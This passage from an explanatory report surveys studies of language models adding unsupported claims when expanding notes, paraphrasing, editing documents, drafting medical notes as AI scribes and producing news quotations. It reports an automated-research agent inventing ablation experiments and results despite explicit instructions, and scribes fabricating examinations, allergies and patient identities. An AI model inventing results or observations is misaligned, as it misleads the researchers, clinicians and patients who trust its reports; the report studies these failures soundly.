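For 12 of the papers, Miyai and colleagues also gave Claude Code a longer overview, averaging 1,492 words. Major contradictions per paper fell from 9.8 to 2.3 with Sonnet 4.6 and from 8.8 to 5.8 with Sonnet 4. Presentation scores also improved, from 3.83 to 4.17 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.49 to 3.64 for Sonnet 4.

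The extra words mostly describe the method and experimental design. One of the papers introduces a system that answers questions about a week of video by first retrieving relevant clips. The short overview says that the system retrieves the "top-k" evidence but doesn't give a value for *k*. The long one gives the value, three clips of 30 seconds each, and the formula that ranks them. An agent with only the short overview has to find the number in the code, leave it out or make it up.

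Based on length alone, we would expect a smaller improvement from the longer overview. Suppose a finished paper has 5,000 words and 8 claims per 100 words, or 400 claims in total. At the same density, the short overview would supply 37 of them and the long one 119. The number of missing claims would then drop from 363 to 281, or by 23%, whereas contradictions fell by 77% with Sonnet 4.6 and by 34% with Sonnet 4.

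Part of the difference arises because this sum leaves out claims that come from the tables, figures and code. If there are 200 of these, the shortfall drops from 163 to 81. Adding eighty claims to the overview also helps more if they are about the method rather than the motivation, because agents make most of their errors in the method and experiments.

However, the arithmetic can't explain why the two models differ. Both wrote up the same 12 papers from the same overviews, so they had the same shortfall, yet Sonnet 4.6 gained far more from the longer version. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 also worked from identical material, and they made 10.2 and 3.0 contradictions respectively. The number of added claims that are wrong depends on whether the model searches the code, keeps to general statements or guesses.

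Both Claude models improved, Sonnet 4.6 by a large margin, but the exact figures are uncertain because 12 papers are a small sample. With the short overview, Sonnet 4 averaged 8.8 contradictions on these papers and 12.0 on all 51, so the 12 were evidently easier for it. The comparison did not include Codex.

Longer records did not reduce the errors in Niu and colleagues' restaurant overviews, but those overviews did not need the extra material. An overview of 463 words is a small fraction of the length of the paper an agent has to write. More source material is therefore most likely to help when the source is short compared with the output, as the engineer's notes are.

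*PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar task, using a system of several agents that writes papers from a summary of the idea and a log of results. It compared summaries averaging about 590 words with summaries averaging about 1,070. Judge models preferred the papers written from the longer summaries in 43% to 56% of pairs and those from the shorter ones in 18% to 24%, and the rest were ties. For introductions and reviews of earlier research, the two were about even. The system could search for publications and confirm that they existed, which suggests that short notes matter less when the writer can look things up. The judges rated quality, not agreement with the notes, so the comparison doesn't show whether shorter notes led to more invention.

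### Telling the writer not to invent

Instructions not to fill gaps, which worked well for questions in Mohammadi's pilot, have worked less well in longer writing tasks.

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models between two and ten news articles or conversations and asked for a summary of what these contained on a topic that none of them covered. They told the models to answer "No insights found" if nothing was relevant. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway in up to 44% of cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in up to 79%. The best of the five, an open Llama 3.1 model, did so in about 29%. The models failed more often when they were given more documents.

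All five models are now old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. The same study is also known for finding that models hallucinated up to 75% of the content of their summaries. Belem and colleagues counted a point as hallucinated if it matched none of the points they expected, so this figure doesn't measure how much was fabricated. When they read more than 700 points themselves, most of the errors were off-topic, repetitive or too general.

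Instructions also proved too weak in the automated researcher that Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues built for *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025). The system starts from a published paper and its code, devises an improvement, runs experiments and writes a new paper. Claude Code did most of the writing. An AI reviewer then criticised the draft, and the agent revised it. When the reviewer said there were too few ablation studies (experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributes), the agent often made some up.

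To stop the agent from inventing results, the team added an instruction that included the words "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS" and gave the agent a structured summary of the real experiments, with the settings and outcome of each. The instruction alone was not enough, because the agent still tended to invent results until it had enough real ones to report.

Even with both remedies, the agent still invented some content. The team compared three finished papers with the code and results, and found that at least two described additional experiments nobody had run. These appeared in the ablations and further analysis, where a reader is less likely to notice them than in the main results. The agent also gave plausible but groundless reasons for a method's success and claimed effects that the figures did not show.

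This is a developers' account of problems they saw, so it shows that such fabrication occurs but not how often. The team considered these three papers the best of 18, so the others may well be worse.

The result probably differs from Mohammadi's because the tasks demand different things. Only specific content seems to satisfy a request for more ablation studies, as with the compulsory fields in Usman's forms. The more effective remedy in this project was to supply more real information, which was also what worked in the overview test.

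Numbers are easier to keep accurate than explanations. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites an evaluation of an early automated researcher in which four of seven papers contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a newer system that recalculates every number in a paper from the raw results. Two people audited five papers by hand, two from this system and three from a single Claude Code agent without such checks. The numbers were almost always right in both groups.

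The remaining errors were claims broader than the evidence. For example, a claim might cover linear classifiers in general when the study had tested only logistic regression. The system's automatic check had passed such sentences because each was linked to a finding that the data supported. Nguyen and Bagci then had the system list what each study had not tested, and the check caught four of the five overreaching sentences instead of three. Five sentences are too few to show how well this works, but the audit suggests that a writer with full access to the results may still exaggerate what they show, even with no need to make up figures.

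### Asking for more words

The comparisons of short and long notes varied the source but kept the type of output the same. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the requested length instead. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They split each biography into single facts, which a language model checked against Wikipedia and, if that failed, against Google search results. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

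These declines are small, but longer texts also contain more facts. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography is five times as long as a 100-word one but has between eight and nine times as many unsupported facts.

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes. The first was that one mistake leads to others. They put an error, such as a false date of birth, into the opening sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o continue. The rest of the text was about as accurate as before. The second was that accuracy falls simply because a lot of text comes before. They asked for a 200-word account of a person's career after passages of varying length on another topic, and its accuracy stayed at about 92.5%.

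The third explanation, called "facts exhaustion", fitted the results. Under this explanation, a model first uses the facts it can state most reliably, then turns to less certain ones when it has to keep writing. When GPT-4o wrote one 400-word text on a person's early life and another on their career, 86.0% of the facts had support. When it split each text equally between the two topics, the figure rose to 88.3%. Both setups produced 400 words on each topic, but in the second the model never wrote more than 200 words on one topic at a time.

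A model writing from memory can run out of facts as the text gets longer, just as it can when writing from notes. It can draw on hundreds of facts about a famous person before it has to guess, but the engineer's notes give it only four, so extra length should lead to more fabrication there. The biographies don't test this, because GPT-4o wrote them without a source. They measure factuality rather than faithfulness to a source, and they cover only one model, which is now old.

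Long texts can go wrong even when the model has plenty of facts to work from. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small models summarise long documents in up to 30% of the original length, so the models always had more material than they needed. The team divided each summary into five equal parts and scored how well the document supported the claims in each part. For Llama 3.1 8B, the last part scored 3 to 12 points (out of 100) below the average of the other four. Two of the other models showed a similar decline, but Mistral 7B mostly did not. Scores for summaries written by people dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end.

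Yang and colleagues suggest that as a model writes, it pays more attention to its own earlier text and less to the document. In Llama, attention to the generated text was nearly four times as high for the last sentence as for the first or middle one, while in Mistral it hardly changed. This fits the pattern, but a comparison of only two models is weak evidence of a cause. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that preceding text made no difference, although GPT-4o was writing from memory in that test, without a source document.

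The remedy depends on the cause. When the source has plenty of material, working through it in pieces can help. In a test on documents of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Llama summarised each document section by section and then merged the results, which reduced the drop in the last part from 10 points to 2. An engineer with four short notes has nothing to divide up and would do better to add more notes.

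## Do paraphrase and light editing add claims too?

Suppose the engineer writes the pump report in full and asks a model only to correct the grammar or improve the wording. The new version should make the same claims as the old one. If it is also the same length, a shortage of material can't explain any claims the model adds, because the original already had enough to fill the space.

Models also add claims when they paraphrase or lightly edit text, but the number is harder to estimate because most studies measure changes in meaning and don't count additions.

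### Five ways to revise an essay

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared models' revisions with the writers' own. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had revised their first draft after an expert commented on it. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model revised the same first drafts, with and without the expert's comments, under five separate instructions: revise the essay, rewrite it at a similar length, revise it for grammar, treat it as an opening and finish it, or expand on its ideas.

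One of the essays opens with an accident. Friends of the student's roommate were driving to her birthday celebration when they swerved on a "windy and slippery road" and hit a tree. The student revised much of the essay but left this sentence alone. GPT-5 mini's versions differ in what they add to the story:

| Instruction | Added to the story of the accident |
|---|---|
| Revise for grammar | Nothing |
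| Rewrite at a similar length | The accident "has haunted" the student |
| Revise | The road was icy, and impaired judgment and a lapse of attention helped cause the crash |
| Finish | The accident was preventable, and tiredness helped cause it |
| Expand | The student remembers the trip as "laughing, distracted, in a rush" |

The student was not in the car, so the last addition is an invented memory, the same kind of fabrication as "I informed the site manager" in the pump report. This is one essay and one model, but it shows that asking a model to revise or reword text can be enough to make it invent details.

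AI models can add claims even when asked to correct grammar. Another student argued that self-driving cars are more trouble than they are worth. GPT-5 mini's grammar revision of that essay contains at least five claims that are not in the draft: hackers could disable safety features, the results could be worse than ordinary human mistakes, AI struggles with the cues that drivers react to, employers would face extra costs, and regulated testing should continue. The last claim softens the student's conclusion.

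Abdulhai and colleagues give a shorter example from Claude Haiku. A student wrote that a slow transition to self-driving cars would cause "lingering tension", and that perhaps America was not ready because the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages. Haiku's grammar edit added that the tension would last "until production costs are reduced". It also reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and made the conclusion more certain by dropping "perhaps". The published example shows only this passage, so the student may have mentioned production costs elsewhere.

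The expert's comments probably explain some of these additions. In the main experiment, the models received the comments together with the instruction, and the comments covered the argument and evidence as well as the language. The student who opposed self-driving cars also wrote more about hackers in the second draft, presumably because the expert had asked for it. Such comments conflict with a request to fix the grammar. Without the comments, the three models' grammar edits shifted the essays' meaning by 0.010 to 0.013 on one scale. With them, Gemini's edits shifted it by 0.033 and GPT-5 mini's by 0.042.

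### What a distance between two texts can show

These shifts are distances between embeddings. An embedding model represents a text as a list of numbers, or a point in space, and places texts with similar meanings close together. The distance between a draft and its revision therefore roughly measures how much the meaning changed. The figures below come from a second embedding model, MiniLM, which has a different scale.

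| Instruction | Expert's comments | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise for grammar | No | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| Rewrite at a similar length | No | 0.347 | 0.240 |
| Rewrite at a similar length | Yes | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| Expand | Yes | 0.354 | 0.383 |

Rewriting an essay at a similar length shifted it almost as far as expanding it did. Abdulhai and colleagues call the rewriting condition "minimal edits", but they only told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. The result therefore applies to free paraphrase and is weak evidence about light correction, for which the grammar row is better evidence.

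The distance an essay moves doesn't measure how many claims a revision added. Changing "slippery" to "icy" adds a fact but would hardly move the essay's position. A change of style could move it much further without adding any facts. The models changed the style a great deal, using 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives in the similar-length rewrites.

The students' own revisions changed their essays less than the models' revisions did, but some students added whole arguments. The student who described the accident added their own claims that self-driving cars would put taxi drivers out of work and ruin insurers.

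Distances can also miss serious errors. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) compared embedding similarity with detailed checks of edited documents. Similarity to the original tended to be high even when the edited document contained serious errors.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini. Essays by heavy users of the model were 69% more likely to take no side than essays by people who wrote without it. The heavy users felt that their essays were less in their own voice but were about as satisfied with them. They had chosen to rely on the model, though, so they may already have differed from the other writers. The essays also had no earlier drafts to compare them with, so the experiment can't show which claims came from the model.

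### The same facts, stated more firmly

A paraphrase can go beyond its source without introducing a new subject. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a chest X-ray report listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind the breastbone. The small open model Qwen3 8B paraphrased the report and gave the disease as the cause. The report does not support that added claim, even though the claim's medical terms all come from it.

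In a test of how often paraphrasing changes a sentence's certainty, five models paraphrased 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from X-ray reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version of each sentence expressed more certainty. The versions were unlabeled, and it judged each pair twice, in opposite orders. Depending on the model, the paraphrase differed in certainty from the original in 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the medical ones. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

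These rates are approximate, because people often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. Agreement among the human raters was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judge model matched the raters' consensus better than the average rater did, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single model's rate.

Larger models had the same problem. On the X-ray sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 raised the certainty in 17% of its paraphrases, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each did so in 16%. Rewriting in newspaper style caused more distortion than paraphrasing. In that task, the five original models changed the certainty of 44% to 75% of the scientific sentences. Human-written news reports of the same findings did so in 24% of cases, although their writers were not working under the same instructions.

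### Rewriting the rewrite

People often revise a text several times, and each revision may start from the last version instead of the original. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a process without memory, in which each step receives only the instruction and the previous output. If one step adds a claim, the next step's input doesn't show that the claim was missing from the original.

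Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own paraphrases up to five times. Certainty changed mostly at the first step in the scientific sentences, but kept rising in the X-ray sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Words expressing doubt were about three times as frequent in the X-ray sentences as in the scientific ones, which may have given the models more to remove at each step.

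Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, come closest to counting the unsupported claims that build up over repeated translation. They had small open models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. After each round, a judge model scored the English version by the share of its facts that the original supports, so additions and contradictions both lowered the score.

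In one text, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated the text into Thai and back. In the version after ten rounds, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock had come loose from it. In the version after fifty, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion. The bus contradicts the original, while the explosion is an addition.

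How quickly a text changed depended on the languages and models. With French as the only other language, Llama lost supported facts slowly. When each round passed through both French and Thai, with Llama and Mistral 7B assigned at random to each step, the original supported only about 6% of the facts after ten rounds. But translating into a language that a model handles badly is a severe test, and these models are small and old.

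In a smaller experiment, the models reworded 30 news articles in English up to 100 times, after being told to preserve the full meaning. The share of supported facts fell steadily without clearly levelling off. So paraphrasing a text enough times adds or changes facts even without translation. Few people would reword a text 100 times, so the first few rewordings matter more in practice.

Choosing more predictable words can help a model preserve facts, but not how certain the original text was about them. When Mohamed and colleagues set Llama to choose almost always the most probable next word, it lost a few facts in the first two rounds of French translation and then stabilised. Belem and colleagues found that a similar setting changed the certainty of more sentences, mostly by raising it.

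### Twenty edits to one document

Laban and colleagues tested stronger models on longer documents. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, subtitles and computer code. Each editing task has an instruction that reverses it, so a perfect model would end with the document it started with. In one example, the steps are:

1. The model splits a charity's ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense.
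2. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program written for that type of document compares the result with the original. It ignores harmless changes, such as 0.2 kilograms of butter instead of 200 grams.

Each test has ten such pairs of edits, or 20 in all. The table gives the average score out of 100 for the three best of the 19 models and for one older model.

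| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost an average of 25 points over 20 edits, which Laban and colleagues describe as corrupting 25% of the document's content. The score falls when a model loses or alters material as well as when it invents some, so the 25% doesn't measure invented content alone.

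The researchers separated deletion from corruption by counting elements such as ingredients or ledger entries before and after the edits. If a recipe keeps nine of its ten ingredients and scores 0.7 out of 1 overall, deletion accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3 lost and corruption for the other 0.2. By this method, deletion explained 70% to 73% of the damage by the weakest models but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose damage was mostly corruption.

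Additions are an unknown part of that corruption, so the benchmark can't give a rate of fabrication. If a model drops the flour from a ten-ingredient recipe and invents some sugar, the recipe still has ten ingredients, so the method records no deletion and counts all the damage as corruption. It would also record no deletion if the model only added an eleventh ingredient. In a separate analysis, Laban and colleagues labelled individual failures and classed 35% as deletions. The other 65% include hallucinations as well as arithmetic errors, duplicated passages and changes of structure.

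The damage was also uneven. For all the models, losses of ten points or more in a single pair of edits accounted for over 80% of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such loss in 62% of its runs. A user who finds no errors in the first few edits could still miss a serious one later.

These tasks are more demanding than correcting a page of prose because the model has to restructure whole documents with unrelated files in its context. Someone who asks for one change could expect results closer to the scores after two edits. Models also scored higher on short documents: in a separate test on five kinds of document, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 after two edits and 91.4 after 20 when the document was about 1,000 tokens long. Newer models probably do better, since the score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 in 16 months.

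### Telling the model to add nothing

Belem and colleagues tested the effect of stricter instructions on paraphrases of scientific sentences. They added three instructions one after another and averaged the results over the five models:

| Prompt | Paraphrases with raised certainty |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase the sentence | 26.7% |
| Also keep the meaning intact | 25.8% |
| Also add no unsupported content | 24.6% |
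| Also keep the level of certainty | 19.4% |

The general instructions made little difference, and the specific one helped more. With all three in place, the models raised certainty roughly as often as they lowered it, but still changed it in 40% of paraphrases, compared with 51% at the start. This experiment measured only certainty, so the ban on unsupported content may have prevented other kinds of additions.

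Mohamed and colleagues compared three translation prompts on 30 news articles, using only Llama 3.1 8B. The strictest prompt, which included an instruction not to "add, omit, or modify any details", preserved the most facts over repeated rounds. It also contained several other rules, so the ban on additions may not fully explain the result.

None of these studies tested whether banning new claims reduces them in ordinary paraphrases. A ban should still work better for paraphrase and light editing than for expansion, because a model asked to correct grammar can do the whole task without adding claims.

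### Fewer additions, and less reason to look for them

Light editing probably adds far fewer claims than expansion, since the grammar edits made without expert comments changed the essays little. Free paraphrase is more likely than light editing to add claims.

However, users have less reason to expect added claims from paraphrase or light editing. An engineer who asks for a grammar check expects to get the same report back and may send it without rereading it.

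Checking is at least easier, because the engineer wrote the full original. After a light grammar edit, a program that highlights differences between two files would clearly show a new condition about production costs. This works less well for free paraphrase. The models replaced far more of the students' wording than the students did, so the program would highlight most of the page. Automatic checks may not help much either, because judge models sometimes miss changes in meaning. Some editing tools now try to warn writers about new information.

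## What do audits and reported cases show about tools in daily use?

Doctors in several countries now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor should check before signing. Although the note is usually much shorter than the conversation, the conversation may contain nothing that belongs under a particular heading, and some of the clearest fabrications appear under such headings.

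### A census of three scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and checked every resulting note for errors. Fox works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. The study tested none of Composo's products, and it identifies the scribes only as A, B and C.

The consultations were 57 recordings of British clinicians with actors, 45 simulated American clinic visits and 40 scenarios that the team wrote, so none involved real patients. Scribes B and C processed audio, while Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes for each consultation, using two templates. The three scribes produced 565 notes, most in August 2026 and the rest in June.

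The team then looked for errors in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 reads every note twelve times. Eleven of the passes each look for one kind of failure, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looks for anything else. The passes produced 13,678 candidate errors, of which the model discarded 7,780 as unimportant.
2. Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, compare each of the remaining 5,898 candidates with the full note and transcript. Their instructions are to reject a candidate if rejecting it is at all defensible.
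3. If the two disagree, GPT-5.4 decides.

Only 618 candidate findings, from 177 notes, passed verification. This means 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Different passes often found the same error, so the team estimates that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. A doctor on the team checked a random sample of 21 findings and upheld 20. An independent clinician checked another 12 and upheld them all.

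The rate was 43% for the British recordings, 28% for the American ones and 17% for the team's own scenarios, so a different mix of consultations would have changed the overall rate. By product, it ranged from 21% for Scribe A to 42% for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues don't treat this as a ranking, partly because Scribe A never had to recognize speech.

The 31.3% figure covers failures of all kinds, not just fabrication. Additions made up 29% of the findings, omissions 23% and wrong statements 33%. These categories don't quite match the terms used for expansion, because the census counts an invented date as a wrong statement.

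Many of the fabrications supplied information that was missing from the audio. None of the products had access to a patient record. When a patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. It described another patient, who had given his name as John Smith, as a 32-year-old woman. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

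Invented dates are a milder form of the same problem. When a patient said that a pain had started "yesterday", Scribe C's note gave the date as 9 August 2026, which the tool had worked out from the day the team played the recording. A scribe in a clinic would have the real date of the visit, and often the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a verified failure falls to 24.8%.

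### Examinations that never took place

In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. Fox and colleagues verified 42 such findings, or about 13 distinct errors, in ten consultations whose transcripts showed that no examination had taken place. All came from Scribes B and C.

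The description of the rash may well have come from the patient. Fox and colleagues describe these errors as what the patient reports (history) rewritten as what the clinician observes (examination). In that case, the scribe has invented the observation, even if every detail of the rash is in the transcript. A doctor who reads the note later will give a colleague's observation more weight than a patient's description over the telephone. A checker who asked only whether the patient had a rash would find support in the transcript and pass the sentence.

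A temperature that a patient had taken at home similarly appeared in the note among the measurements made at the consultation, with the implausible value of 13.7°C.

Clinical notes usually have separate sections for what the patient reports, what the clinician finds, the assessment and the plan. A telephone call can't supply examination findings, so a heading for them probably leads the scribe to invent some from the patient's own description. This fits Usman's experiment with compulsory fields, in which GPT-5.5 stopped inventing content once a field allowed "insufficient evidence". A scribe could similarly write "not examined (telephone call)", or leave a bracketed gap as some tools for police reports do.

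Fox and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which would require running the same calls with and without the heading. Scribe A produced none of the 42 findings, so the error is avoidable, but Scribe A differed from the other two scribes in its input as well as its templates. There is better evidence that a note's layout affects what a scribe leaves out. In 53 findings, all from Scribe A, the note omitted a working diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. This happened with both of Scribe A's templates, and Fox and colleagues attribute it to the product's note format.

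The ten telephone consultations can't be used to calculate a rate either. The collection has no reliable labels for remote consultations, so nobody knows how many others the scribes wrote up correctly.

Other errors also turned tests and treatments that had only been discussed into things that had happened. One clinician still had to arrange a heart tracing, but the note recorded it as done in the clinic that day. Another offered a choice of two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescriptions. A third suggested a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, but Scribe A recorded "Thumb spica applied".

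### The same notes under four standards

The instruction to reject any candidate that a model could defensibly reject is a strict one. To find out how much it affected the result, Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again under a lenient instruction. The model now had to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The evidence and settings stayed the same. The team had also saved each model's separate verdicts from the census, so it could compare four standards:

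| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with GPT-5.4 to settle ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Between 28% and 97% of the same notes therefore fail, depending on the standard. Replacing one strict model with another alone doubled the share that failed. The second model and the tiebreak, which look like the most careful part of the method, barely changed the total.

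The lenient review kept all 134 errors that the full panel had verified and added 889 more. Many of the added errors would not count as fabrication, such as text placed under the wrong heading. The panel verified 4% of the candidate errors of that type, while the lenient reviewer verified 89%.

The strict panel was also more likely to confirm errors that it could check directly against the text. Across the whole census, it verified 32% of the candidates for wrong doses and measurements and 25% of those for fabricated content. It verified 8% of the candidates from the pass that looked for history written up as examination, and under 5% of those in which a plan or possibility had become a fact. Less strict reviewers would probably find more invented examinations than the 42 findings suggest.

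The clinicians' checks give some reason to think the panel was too strict. Fox and colleagues took 13 possible errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and mixed them with the verified findings. The two clinicians didn't know which these were, and judged all 13 to be genuine errors. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with anything presented as a possible error. The test included no deliberately false items that would have revealed this.

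The headline figure is best read as the share of notes with an error that is hard to dispute. It leaves out errors that weren't flagged in any of the twelve passes. The result about instructions suits a company that sells evaluation tools, but anyone can check it, because the team released its prompts and verdicts and the original run cost only about $530 in model fees. The figures for individual products are harder to check because the team withheld the scribes' names and the notes.

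### Three other measurements

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) covers how the province chose AI scribes for its health services. The purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, sent the same two simulated recordings to every company that bid, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The auditors read the assessors' comments on the 20 successful products and found that nine had fabricated content. Some of their notes included referrals for therapy or orders for blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Others included the phrase "no masses found", which reads like an examination result, although the recordings included no such finding. Twelve of the 20 products named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.

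These results may make the products look better than they are. The companies generated the notes in their own time and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best version. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the total score and had no pass mark, so a product could score zero for accuracy and still win approval.

Only one of the measurements used real patients. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The 31 doctors who volunteered used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They reported hallucinations in 41 notes (11.5%) and omissions in 64 (18%). In nine notes, they gave a hallucination one of the two highest ratings for potential harm. The serious errors of all types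 included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not planned.

The doctors had been in the room, so they could recognise an invented conversation, as the engineer could in the pump report. But they rated the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, without checking them against a recording. Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds, and most of the doctors rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. The form also defined a hallucination as information that was both inaccurate and undiscussed, so it didn't count undiscussed details that the AI had guessed correctly.

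The lowest figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Doctors labelled 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. The researchers worked at Tortus, a company that develops an AI scribe. The figure is an average across 18 experimental set-ups using GPT-4, some of which tested ways of reducing errors, so it does not measure the hallucination rate of a product in clinical use.

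| Study | Material | Judges | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes on simulated consultations, from three products | AI models | Notes with a verified error of any kind | 31.3% |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Notes on two simulated consultations, from 20 products | Medical professionals | Products that fabricated content | 45% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes on real visits, from one product | The doctors who saw the patients | Notes with inaccurate, made-up information | 11.5% |
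| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences by GPT-4 | Doctors | Sentences with a hallucination | 1.47% |

Someone who read only the last column might conclude that GPT-4 was about twenty times as reliable as the three products in the census. The unit of counting alone could produce most of that gap. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors fall at random, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is

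1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%.

Errors tend to cluster, which would lower this figure, and real notes vary in length. The tools may still differ in reliability, but the published rates can't establish that they do. The Ontario figure also depends on whether products or notes are counted. Nine products had fabricated content in one or both of their two notes, so between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes were faulty, or 23% to 45%.

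The rates also differ in what counts as an error and who decides. The census includes omissions, while the other three rates in the table don't. Doctors rating their own notes from memory probably miss errors that a model with the transcript would catch, and people disagree about whether a reasonable clinical inference is an error. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for reported hallucination rates. A hospital choosing a scribe can learn very little from one such rate without knowing how the errors were counted.

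None of the four studies examined notes that clinicians had written themselves. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by a scribe company in which reviewers flagged hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits. Some of the doctors' additions may have been true, like the background that BBC journalists added to their summaries, because doctors see and know things that nobody says aloud. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on recordings of five standardised visits. Thirty raters who didn't know which notes were AI-written scored the human notes higher for every visit. They rated general quality, including thoroughness and organisation, so the scores don't measure how much each group invented.

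Measuring how often errors occur in ordinary use would require a random sample of notes from clinics that hadn't volunteered, a recording of each visit and a published standard for counting errors. The Davis pilot covered real visits, but its doctors volunteered and judged the notes from memory. In the census, which had transcripts and a published standard, the patients were actors or characters in a script. Such audits can establish which errors recur across products and which are dangerous, but not how likely a particular patient's note is to contain one.

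### Quotations that nobody spoke

In journalism, the evidence is mostly individual cases. Quoting someone means reporting both their view and their exact words, but an AI tool can get the view roughly right and still invent the words.

On 14 April 2026, the *New York Times* attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party. It corrected the article on 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. According to the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the remark was an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views that the tool had presented as a quotation, and the reporter should have checked it. The corrected article quotes from a speech Poilievre gave in April. The editors noted that he did not call politicians who changed allegiance "turncoats" in that speech.

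A summary of Poilievre's views became a quotation, much as the scribes turned patients' descriptions in telephone calls into doctors' observations. The summary may have been fair, but readers take words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own.

In a similar case in February, the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article two days after publishing it. The article was about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had been the subject of a hostile post by an AI agent. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) confirms that the article contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and attributed them to someone who had not said them. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that Shambaugh himself had pointed this out.

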